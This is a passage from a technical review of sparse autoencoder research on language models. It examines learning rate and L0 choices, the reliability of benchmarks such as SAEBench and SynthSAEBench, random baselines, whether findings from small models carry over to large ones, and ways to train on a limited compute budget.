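The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Training fails to converge if the rate is too high and wastes compute if it is too low. Gao and colleagues found that the highest rate at which an SAE still converged fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Going from 32,768 latents to 16.8 million therefore lowers that rate by a factor of about 23.

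The best learning rate also depends on the purpose of the run. For SAEs trained to convergence, it was about a quarter of the best rate for SAEs trained to reach the lowest loss on a fixed compute budget. A rate tuned in short runs may therefore be too high for a long run, even at the same width.

Anthropic's researchers extrapolated the learning rate from compute instead of width. They searched for the best rate at several compute budgets and found that it fell approximately as a power law as the budget grew. For the SAE with 34 million latents, they tried a narrow range of rates suggested by this trend and kept the one with the lowest loss. This took more compute than using only the extrapolated rate, but gave them some protection if the trend was slightly wrong.

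Researchers often train every design with the same learning rate, which could favour the design that happens to suit that rate. If the best learning rates of two designs change differently with width, their ranking could also change with width, even though neither design has become better or worse.

### Choosing L0

An SAE with the wrong L0 can mix features together even if it has a latent for each of them. Suppose feature B is present in a fifth of the cases where feature A is, and B also occurs alone. With $k=1$, the SAE can activate only one latent at a time. When both features are present, the latent for A can reduce the error by including some of B in its direction. If this latent fires whenever A is present, always with the same strength, the best amount of B to include is 0.2. The calculation is the same as for feature hedging in *Do the features of a small dictionary survive in a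 larger one?*, but here the SAE has too few active latents instead of too few latents in its dictionary.

When L0 is too high, a TopK SAE has to activate $k$ latents on every token, so some latents fire where their features are absent. *SynthSAEBench* found that as L0 rose from 15 to 45 across SAEs, latents detected more of the true occurrences of their features but also produced more false alarms.

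The artificial activations in that study had 34 active features on average, yet an L0 of about 25 suited most of the SAEs. This is probably because the SAEs had a quarter as many latents as features, so some active features had no latent. In a real language model, researchers don't know how many features are active.

It's also unclear how the best L0 changes with width. A wider SAE has latents for more of the active features, which suggests a higher L0. But wide SAEs also replace pairs of general latents with single specific ones, which suggests a lower L0. A researcher who tunes $k$ on a narrow SAE should therefore retest several values of $k$ at the larger width.

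### Do rankings change with width?

Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity. When they fixed L0 at 128 and varied the number of latents, TopK's error fell faster as width increased, so its lead grew. A comparison using only small SAEs would have shown that TopK was better but understated its advantage.

TopK's lead also depended on the measure. With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, TopK had a larger advantage in preserving the model's predictions than in reducing reconstruction error. But on GPT-2, ReLU latents were more likely to reappear when training was repeated with another seed, so a growing lead in reconstruction doesn't show that TopK latents become more trustworthy.

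Matryoshka SAEs are the other clear case. Karvonen and colleagues found that the advantages of Matryoshka SAEs were most apparent at 65,000 latents, the largest width in the comparison, and might be smaller or absent at smaller widths. An experimenter who tested only SAEs with 4,000 latents could reasonably have concluded that Matryoshka training wasn't worth the extra time.

Both cases involve a particular weakness of the older design. Absorption gets worse as an ordinary SAE gets wider, so preventing it helps more at larger widths. A fix for a problem found mainly in narrow SAEs, such as hedging, might instead become less useful as width increases. Two examples are too few to show that small comparisons generally understate the winner's lead.

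### What SAEBench measures

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs with seven designs, at one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The eight evaluations include loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption and spurious correlation removal (SCR), which earlier sections describe. The other three are:

- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing others. For example, the researchers transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if Gemma then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.
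- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. Switching off the latents for one class should damage that classifier and leave the others unharmed.
- The unlearning test suppresses latents that are active on text about dangerous biology. A good SAE lowers accuracy on questions about that subject without affecting unrelated ones.

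In a comment on the release, Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs with 16,000 latents on 200 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations costs about a dollar. He considered this scale large enough to test ideas such as Matryoshka and BatchTopK. The scale does seem large enough to show whether an idea works, but it may be too small to measure how much the idea helps, since the Matryoshka advantage was clearest at 65,000 latents.

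Absorption and SCR, averaged over SAEs with L0 between 40 and 200, got worse with width for every design tested except Matryoshka. The researchers found it hard to distinguish TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU and P-annealing SAEs, whose designers had mostly aimed at better reconstruction.

SAEBench also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. These use the JumpReLU design, so they can show how that design's results change with width, but not whether the ranking of designs changes. SAEBench compares designs only up to about 65,000 latents.

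### How much of a difference is noise?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checks six of SAEBench's evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. In one test, the study ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents. Only the evaluation's random seed changed, so any difference in scores between runs was noise.

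If $s$ is the standard deviation of the repeated scores, two SAEs evaluated once each have to differ by about

$$t_{0.025,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores contain noise, and $t_{0.025,4}$ allows for the uncertainty of estimating $s$ from only five runs.

| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
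|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. The thresholds for a reliable difference are also too low for comparing designs in general, because they leave out the variation between SAEs trained with different seeds.

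To include that variation, the study trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The versions differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes the training used, a typical choice when refining a method. Only seven of 34 measures reliably separated the versions. Four measured reconstruction, and the other three were two variants of sae-probes and RAVEL's combined score. On several other measures, including SCR with 10 latents switched off, a different version scored best with each of the three seeds.

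The benchmarks agreed more on how to rank the SAEs when the SAEs were very different. In a comparison of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with $k=50$ or $k=100$, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was a moderate 0.44. (A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the SAEs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.) For the similar Matryoshka SAEs, the average was only 0.08. One run per method may therefore be enough to detect a large improvement, but someone choosing between small variations could easily pick the one that had the luckiest seed.

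### Testing the tests with broken and perfect SAEs

A precise test can still measure the wrong thing, so the study damaged a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents in two ways. One version had its decoder directions shuffled, so each latent fired at the usual times but added another latent's direction. The other had random weights and a threshold that kept L0 about the same.

| Evaluation | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
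|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability couldn't detect the shuffled decoder because they depend only on when latents fire. A new training method could therefore damage the decoder badly without lowering either score. Random weights also scored a surprisingly high 0.74 on sparse probing. Without this baseline, a researcher might mistake that score for the result of a weak but useful SAE.

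The study also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and added an oracle, an SAE built to represent 4,096 of those features perfectly. With 10 latents switched off, the oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 switched off, SAEs that matched the true feature directions more closely tended to score lower on SCR (rank correlation −0.64).

Sparse probing tracked the true quality of the SAEs much better, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features the SAEs could be expected to learn. But it couldn't always distinguish between SAEs of different quality. When probes used 16 latents, almost every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy at detecting single features, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

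SCR and TPP also fell during training on Gemma 2 2B when the tests switched off 500 latents, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse. SCR fell with more data for the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs described in *How many training tokens are enough?*, and those falls may come from the test rather than the SAEs.

The study recommends against using SCR or TPP, even though SCR easily detected both broken SAEs. That recommendation weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were two of the five SAEBench measures on which they did best. Their results on the other three (RAVEL, absorption and sparse probing) still count in their favour. The study didn't examine absorption, because that measure diagnoses one specific fault rather than overall quality.

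### How well can a partly random SAE do?

A new method may beat an older one without either having learned the subject model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this by fixing part of an SAE at random values and training the rest. The baselines are:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions never move from their random starting points;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points;
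- a frozen encoder, whose random directions largely determine when each latent fires, while the thresholds and the decoder can still learn.

The researchers trained these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens and 32 latents per activation dimension. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. For each baseline, it shows the better result from two ways of choosing the random directions.

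| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper overstates its results when it concludes that its baselines match fully trained SAEs. Its headline comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each measure. The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAEs on sparse probing but was far behind on the other two measures. The soft-frozen decoder did well on RAVEL but poorly on sparse probing. Across all layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

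The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose $u$ freely, so the latent can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, far more than a random direction would. The encoder is free to learn exactly when the feature occurs. The paper calculates that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting direction. This is correct, but a latent doesn't need to be that close to a feature to carry information about it.

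Automated interpretability scores were closer, at 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Each score came from one run with 200 latents, which is probably too few to establish a difference that small. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. A list of interpretable latents is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the features its subject model uses.

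A wider dictionary is also more likely to include a latent that matches a concept by chance, which could raise sparse probing scores even if the SAE hasn't learned better features. Comparisons between widths therefore need a random baseline of the same width for each SAE. The layer matters too, because at layer 19 of Gemma every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on RAVEL, so the test could hardly distinguish trained SAEs from random ones.

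The study suggests another reason to distrust comparisons based on very short runs. After 5% of training, or about 25 million tokens, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. The winner of a comparison this early may be the design that makes better use of random directions.

SAEBench includes a different random baseline, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on both the final version of Pythia-1B and a randomly initialised copy. The SAEs trained on the final version generally scored much higher, except on TPP. This is encouraging, but the researchers caution that most of the scores are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

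### SynthSAEBench

Artificial activations avoid much of this uncertainty because the experimenter knows the true features. *SynthSAEBench* argues that earlier artificial datasets were too small and unrealistic to compare designs. Some had fewer than ten independent features, and researchers often built new data for each paper, so results weren't comparable across papers.

The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only when its more general parent does. Training a 4,096-latent SAE on 200 million of these activations takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU.

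The results reproduce several findings from SAEs on language models. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite reconstructing the activations relatively poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally. SAE latents were worse at detecting features than simple supervised classifiers, with the best SAEs reaching an average F1 score of about 0.88 compared with 0.97 for the classifiers.

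These SAEs fell short even though every feature was a single direction, so the shortfall can't come from features that an SAE is unable to represent. It may come partly from feature hedging, because the dictionary is deliberately narrower than the list of features.

The benchmark also showed that the latents of Matching Pursuit SAEs matched the true features poorly, even though these SAEs gave the best reconstruction of any design tested. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects its active latents one at a time, whereas an ordinary SAE selects them all at once. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains.

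To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even as its latents became less like the true features. The researchers concluded that Matching Pursuit was exploiting accidental overlaps between features. On a language model, a researcher would have seen only the excellent reconstruction and might have judged Matching Pursuit the best design.

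### What artificial data can't settle

A ranking on artificial data depends on assumptions about what real features are like. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the features were independent and had no hierarchy. When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. When their frequencies varied, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage over BatchTopK on this data, but they did best in *SynthSAEBench*, where the data had the kind of hierarchy that Matryoshka training is designed for.

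The two studies also differed in how much their features overlapped. In *SynthSAEBench*, a feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour is typically about 0.15. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, as in the other study, it would be about 0.36. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that its overlap is similar to that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but nobody knows how many features Gemma has.

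*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, because partly random TopK SAEs again came close to the fully trained one. TopK may still recover real features better than other designs, since the tests on Gemma can't measure recovery directly.

Even within *SynthSAEBench*, changing one assumption could change which design did best. When each feature's strength varied much more between occurrences, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty matched the true directions better than any other design. The benchmark also assumes every feature is a straight direction, so it can't test how well a design handles features that form curves or other shapes.

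The standard benchmark uses a single SAE width, so it doesn't show whether its rankings would hold in wider SAEs. Researchers could test this by increasing both the number of features and the number of latents. The software can handle a million features, but generating 100 million activations then takes about four hours, compared with five minutes for the standard 16,384 features.

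## Do results on small language models hold for large ones?

The main qualitative findings from small language models have held in much larger ones. SAEs still produce interpretable latents, wider SAEs still split them into more specific ones, and changing a latent still changes the model's output in the expected way. Numerical results hold less well. At the same sparsity, a larger subject model needs a wider SAE to reach the same reconstruction error. The clearest evidence comes from models whose sizes are secret, so outsiders can't calculate how much wider the SAE has to be.

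### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer in 2023 for practical reasons. It probably had fewer features than a larger model, so a small dictionary might cover most of them. Each latent's effect on the output was also nearly linear, which made it easy to calculate. The researchers warned that this near-linearity might limit how far their results generalise. If latents act almost directly on the output, features have an extra reason to be linear directions, and that reason may not apply in a model with many layers.

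Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues tried the method on the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic's customers were using. The table compares the two studies.

| Claim | One-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Latents are easier to interpret than neurons | A human rater's median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons | 100 random latents scored significantly higher than 100 random neurons in an automated test |
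| Latents aren't just copies of neurons | The neuron closest to a latent for base64 (data written as letters and digits) had a correlation of 0.18 with it | 82% of sampled latents had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3 |
| Latents split as the SAE gets wider | One base64 latent became three, then many more | One San Francisco latent became two, then eleven |
| Latents can steer the model | Holding a latent for Arabic script at its maximum produced matching text | Holding the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum made Claude identify as the bridge |

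All four claims therefore held in a production model, even though the method could have failed there for reasons that would not appear in a one-layer model.

The small model's latents were quite different from those in Claude 3 Sonnet. They mostly reflected shallow knowledge, such as which nouns tend to follow "the" in a biology text. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. When the researchers held it at a high value, Claude predicted an error message for correct code. Holding it at a strongly negative value made Claude predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

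Another latent fired on the names of functions that add, including those that only call another function that adds. Forcing it to fire on a function that multiplies made Claude write that the function returned the sum of its inputs.

Some latents also responded to the same concept in different forms. The researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent on each version. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. By contrast, the Arabic latent in the one-layer model responded to Arabic script, whether the language was Arabic, Farsi or Urdu.

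The two studies differed in more than the size of the subject model, so model size, though the obvious explanation for these abstract latents, may not be the only one. The 2023 SAEs read the neurons of an MLP block, while the 2024 ones read the residual stream halfway through the model. Even the narrowest 2024 SAE was eight times as wide as the widest from 2023. But a model with only one layer has little capacity to detect an error in a program, so an SAE of any width would probably have found no latent for such errors in it. The absence of a kind of latent in a small model is therefore very weak evidence that large models lack it too.

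### Tests that became harder

Specificity is how often a concept is present when a latent fires, and sensitivity is how often the latent fires when the concept is present. In their small study, Bricken and colleagues could measure both for concepts such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, because they could identify the right text from its characters alone. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fired. Across 40 million tokens, the latent's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the presence of the script.

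A list of characters can't identify sarcasm or a bug in a program, so Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the text that activated a latent matched the latent's description. For the four latents they tested this way, strong activations matched well and weak ones less well. Sensitivity was harder to measure because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. Absorption reduces sensitivity and gets worse as ordinary SAEs get wider, so it is hardest to measure in the large models and wide SAEs where it is likely to matter most.

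The steering tests are also not quite equivalent. In the one-layer model, the researchers held latents at the highest value they had observed. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they often used three to ten times the highest observed value. The Sonnet experiments show that a direction can control the model's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of what the latent does at its usual strength. There is more evidence for the addition latent, which was among the ten latents with the largest estimated effect when Claude ran code that involved an addition function.

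A one-layer model also can't reveal problems that involve several layers. In a deeper model, a single feature may be spread over latents at different layers, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. An SAE at one layer then captures only part of the feature. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it should in theory reduce this problem, and McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on Gemma 3 partly to recover such features.

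### Larger models need wider SAEs

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues asked whether the ideal expansion factor stays constant as the subject model grows. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI partly answered this in 2024 by training SAEs on a series of increasingly large models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, ending with GPT-4 itself. They used $k=32$ for every SAE and placed each one at the same relative position in its model.

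Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the SAE got wider (a worse exponent). The paper uses the same notation for these curves as for SAEs trained to convergence, so the number of training tokens probably wasn't fixed.

To see why the exponent matters, suppose that the error above the floor is $a\,n^{-b}$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the subject model. The width needed to bring this error down to a target $\varepsilon$ is

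$$n = \left(\frac{a}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/b}$$

Halving the target multiplies the necessary width by $2^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 0.20 for a small model and 0.15 for a large one, halving the error would take 32 times as many latents in the small model and about 100 times as many in the large one. (These exponents are invented for illustration.)

A fixed expansion factor already gives a larger model a wider SAE, because its activations have more dimensions. We can't tell from OpenAI's result whether that increase is too small, since the width needed could grow faster or slower than the number of dimensions. But if the exponents differ, the two models can't need the same expansion factor at every target error. Suppose a factor of 8 gives both models the same error. With the exponents above, halving that error would take a factor about three times as high in the larger model as in the smaller one.

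Holding $k$ constant may also exaggerate the effect of model size. A larger model might have more features active on each token, so 32 latents would leave out more of them. If researchers let $k$ grow with the model, the difference in width might be smaller, but a person would have to interpret more active latents per token. Researchers can't tell from a series with constant $k$ how much of the extra error comes from each cause.

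Latents may also be less clear in larger models. Gao and colleagues report that a large share of randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, didn't yet fit a single concept well enough. They thought better techniques, more latents and more training tokens might solve this. Their SAE with 16 million latents was far wider than any in the one-layer study, so a large dictionary doesn't guarantee that latents in a large model will be as clear as those in a small one.

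### One recipe for five sizes of Gemma

Gemma Scope 2 is well suited to separating the effect of the subject model's size from the effect of the SAE's size. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, using the same learning rate and batch size for every run. For each model, they trained residual-stream SAEs at four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through), with the same four widths, from about 16,000 to a million latents, and the same L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150.

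Since the widths are the same, the expansion factor falls as the model grows. An SAE with 16,384 latents has an expansion factor of about 26 in the smallest model, where activations have 640 dimensions, and about 3 in the largest, where they have 5,376. If OpenAI's trend also holds for Gemma, SAEs with the same width and L0 should have higher error in the 27B model than in the smaller ones.

The suite can be used to test that prediction, but the published evaluation isn't enough to confirm or reject it. The paper's curves for reconstruction and automated interpretability are for the 1B model. Wider SAEs and higher L0 values improved reconstruction there but had little effect on interpretability. The paper does compare how often latents fire in models of different sizes. At every size, most latents fired rarely, and a strong enough penalty could eliminate all latents that fired on more than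 10% of tokens. This suggests that one set of training settings can produce usable SAEs over a hundredfold range of model sizes, but not that the SAEs are equally good.

The results in earlier sections also show that the direction of an effect carries over better than its size. SAE stitching carried over to other models after researchers changed its similarity threshold, and the curve for repeated data did so after they refit its formula. Gao and colleagues found qualitatively similar results whenever they ran the same experiment on GPT-2 small and on GPT-4 models.

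A researcher can reasonably expect a well-tested effect to appear in a larger model, but would need to measure any threshold, exponent or recommended width again.

### Do different models have the same features?

If a small and a large model represented the same features, a researcher could study the small one and look for the same latents in the large one. Testing whether they do is harder than comparing two SAEs on one model, because the two models' activations usually have different numbers of dimensions, so the cosine similarity between decoder directions isn't defined. Researchers can instead run both models on the same text and measure how strongly the activations of a latent from one model correlate with those of a latent from the other.

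Bricken and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder latents from two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They matched each latent from the first model to the one in the second whose activity was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. Latents therefore reappeared more reliably than neurons, though many matches were far from exact.

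Latents that fire together can still appear to have different effects. Two of the matched latents fired on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, and their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their estimated effects across all output tokens were negatively correlated. Both strongly raised the probability of the full stop that follows the abbreviation. Their effects on all the other tokens were small and probably interference. When the researchers gave weight only to tokens that came next in the text, latents with similar activity usually had similar effects.

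This comparison was the easiest possible because the models shared an architecture, size and training data. He and colleagues cite later work suggesting that SAE latents also reveal similarities between different architectures better than neurons do. Neither result shows what share of a large model's features a small model has. The abstract latents in Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that many of a large model's features have no counterpart in a very small one, but simple features, such as those for a particular script, may be much more widely shared.

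### Chat-tuned models and longer texts

Developers first train a base model to predict text and then tune it to answer users. If an SAE for the base model also works on the tuned version, researchers don't need to train another. He et al. tested this with 64 residual-stream SAEs from Llama Scope, two for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the chat-tuned model on about 4,000 conversations and replaced its activations with the SAEs' reconstructions.

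At every layer except the last, He and colleagues found no significant increase in L0 or in the damage to the model's predictions. At the middle layer, inserting the SAE with 131,072 latents raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and by only 0.090 in the chat-tuned one. They suggest that predictions on chat text are less sensitive to small errors in the activations, so the smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean the SAE fit the tuned model better. Because the model and the text changed together, the experiment can't show how much tuning alone affected the SAE.

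For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started with the base models' SAEs and continued training them for the chat-tuned models on Gemma's own responses to real user prompts. They cite earlier Google DeepMind work that found this further training usually doesn't require replacing many latents. Starting from the base SAE also makes it easier to compare a latent before and after tuning.

Templeton and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer. They trained the Claude SAEs on the chat-tuned model from the start, but used ordinary text instead of conversations. The latents could still steer Claude's answers to prompts in its usual chat format.

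Small experiments often use short passages, which may also limit how far their results generalise. Llama Scope trained its SAEs on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, then tested two of them, both at the middle layer, on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. L0 could change because the researchers had replaced the fixed $k$ with a threshold after training. Since the SAEs were using more latents, the increase in error at a constant L0 would probably be somewhat larger. The loss of quality is still modest for passages eight times as long.

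The same may not hold for SAEs trained on much shorter passages. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their 64-token passages may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. A low error on short passages can't show whether an SAE captures features that the model uses only in a long argument or conversation.

### What outsiders can't check

For safety and competitive reasons, Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on certain plots, and used a simplified tokenizer in the publication. When He and colleagues compared large SAE projects, they had to list the expansion factors for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 as proprietary.

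If Claude 3 Sonnet's activations had 8,192 dimensions, the three SAEs would have expansion factors from 128 to 4,096. With 12,288 dimensions, the range would be about 85 to 2,731. Both dimension counts are guesses based on other large models. Without the real count, nobody outside Anthropic can say whether a small SAE on an open model has the same expansion factor as one of the Claude SAEs, or how the necessary width grew between the one-layer transformer and Claude.

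OpenAI's series has the same limitation, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's parameter count. Outsiders know the direction of the trend but can't relate it to model size. Gao and colleagues released trained SAEs for open models, but for the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 they released only a tool for viewing its latents. Anthropic also published examples of text that activates its SAEs' latents. Other researchers can judge whether such examples look coherent, but they can't run new text through the models, measure the error themselves or train a second SAE to see which latents reappear.

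Some later projects disclosed more about the SAE than about the subject model. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described an SAE trained on GPT-4o. Its width and number of training tokens are public, but GPT-4o's parameter count isn't. The SAE was also trained on the base model, not the version used in ChatGPT. Projects on open models are easier to check, because anyone with enough hardware can run Gemma 3 or the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking and train new SAEs on their activations. Experiments on these models can show whether a trend continues at larger sizes, but applying that trend to a closed model still means assuming that its activations behave similarly.

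## How can a small budget support a wider claim?

A group with one GPU can extend its experiments by reducing the compute needed for training, by studying only one kind of text, or by using SAEs that a larger laboratory has released. It can also use some of its runs to test a prediction based on the others. That leaves less compute for the widest SAE, but gives direct evidence about whether a result changes with width.

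### Sparse kernels and Switch SAEs

Software that skips inactive latents relies on sparse kernels, GPU routines that leave out multiplications by zero. Gao and colleagues used one kernel to multiply by only the active latents and another to calculate their gradients. The encoder's forward pass then took up much of the remaining compute, because a TopK SAE has to calculate every latent before it can find the largest ones.

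*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) has since made OpenAI's kernel about 5% faster, at a width of 65,536, by calculating the error inside the decoder step. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports training steps 2.9 times as fast for cross-layer transcoders on 128 GPUs, partly because sparse decoding reduced the traffic between GPUs. Sparse kernels do the same calculation as ordinary software, apart from rounding, so using them adds no doubt about whether a result generalises.

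A Switch SAE also avoids most of the encoder's work, but it changes what the SAE learns. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the dictionary into $N$ small SAEs, called experts. For each activation, a router calculates a probability for every expert and picks the most probable one, $i$. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = p_i\,E_i(x - b) + b$$

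where $E_i$ is the chosen expert, $p_i$ is its probability and $b$ is a bias. Multiplying by $p_i$ lets training adjust the router, and an extra loss encourages it to use all the experts equally. With $n$ latents in total, training takes about $12nd/N$ operations per token instead of $12nd$.

The main experiments used GPT-2 small, with about 820 million tokens from layer 8. With $k=32$, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute, but they needed more latents. At equal width they were slightly worse, likely in part because between 5% and 10% of their latents had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with almost none in TopK SAEs. These copies arise because features that occur in several experts' inputs need a latent in each expert.

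Mudide and colleagues also tried a Switch SAE with 65,536 latents and eight experts on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. It explained 95.5% of the variance, compared with 96.1% for a TopK SAE of the same width. Quality dropped more on the outputs of attention and MLP blocks in GPT-2. At layer 8, loss recovered on attention outputs fell from 0.938 to 0.848. The gap in error between Switch and TopK SAEs of equal width shrank as width increased, but nobody has shown that it disappears at millions of latents. Mudide and colleagues also didn't test steering or circuit tracing, which duplicated latents could complicate.

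Researchers with small budgets may save less than the headline figure. For an SAE with 65,536 latents at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, eight experts would cut the SAE's arithmetic from 1.8 billion operations per token to 0.2 billion. Running the language model still takes about 2 billion, so the total falls by only about 40%. The SAE's weights and optimiser state also take as much memory as before, unless the researcher spreads the experts over several GPUs.

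### Training with fewer bits

Quantised training stores numbers with fewer bits, which reduces memory use. A weight and Adam's two running averages take 12 bytes in full precision, but only 4 bytes with a 16-bit weight and 8-bit averages.

chanind-goodfire tested eleven combinations of precision on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B, with 32,768 latents and 500 million tokens. Using 16-bit weights had almost no effect on quality. Using 8-bit averages lowered the sparse probing score on Gemma by 0.0027, less than the variation between full-precision runs with different seeds. But it did great damage to the reconstruction of rare, very large activations. On tokens at the start of a sequence, which the researchers had left out of training, the error was 23 times as high as in full precision.

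Stochastic rounding reduced the error to about twice that of full precision, with no extra memory and about 1.6% more time. Ordinary rounding always discards an update too small to change a stored number, whereas stochastic rounding sometimes rounds it up, with a probability that preserves the update on average.

The million-latent SAE also depended on recomputation. The software discarded the largest intermediate values and recalculated them in blocks when needed, which roughly halved memory use and made each step 31% to 39% slower in two tests. Full precision with recomputation reached 524,288 latents on an 80 GB GPU, so lower precision allowed only one further doubling.

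An SAE that fits in memory can still take too long to train well. The million-latent SAE took 0.78 seconds per batch of 4,096 tokens. At that speed, training on 500 million tokens would take 27 hours but provide fewer than 500 tokens per latent. Matching the typical small run's 15,000 tokens per latent would take about five weeks.

chanind-goodfire argues that the comparison at 32,768 latents should carry over to wider SAEs because probing scores were nearly the same from 32,768 to 524,288 latents. This is weak evidence. The scores spanned 0.017, while the smallest difference the test could reliably detect was 0.028. Error on the excluded tokens, measured relative to each SAE's error on ordinary tokens, varied 690-fold across the same SAEs. There were no full-precision runs to compare with in that experiment, so the effect of low precision at half a million latents remains unknown.

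Low precision can also bias a comparison between designs. With the same sparsity coefficient, a JumpReLU SAE had 17 active latents per token in full precision and 70 with 8-bit averages. In a shorter test with one seed, keeping the averages in full precision for the thresholds alone largely corrected this. A researcher who compared quantised JumpReLU and TopK SAEs without checking L0 could easily mistake this effect of low precision for a difference in quality between the designs.

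### Training on one kind of text

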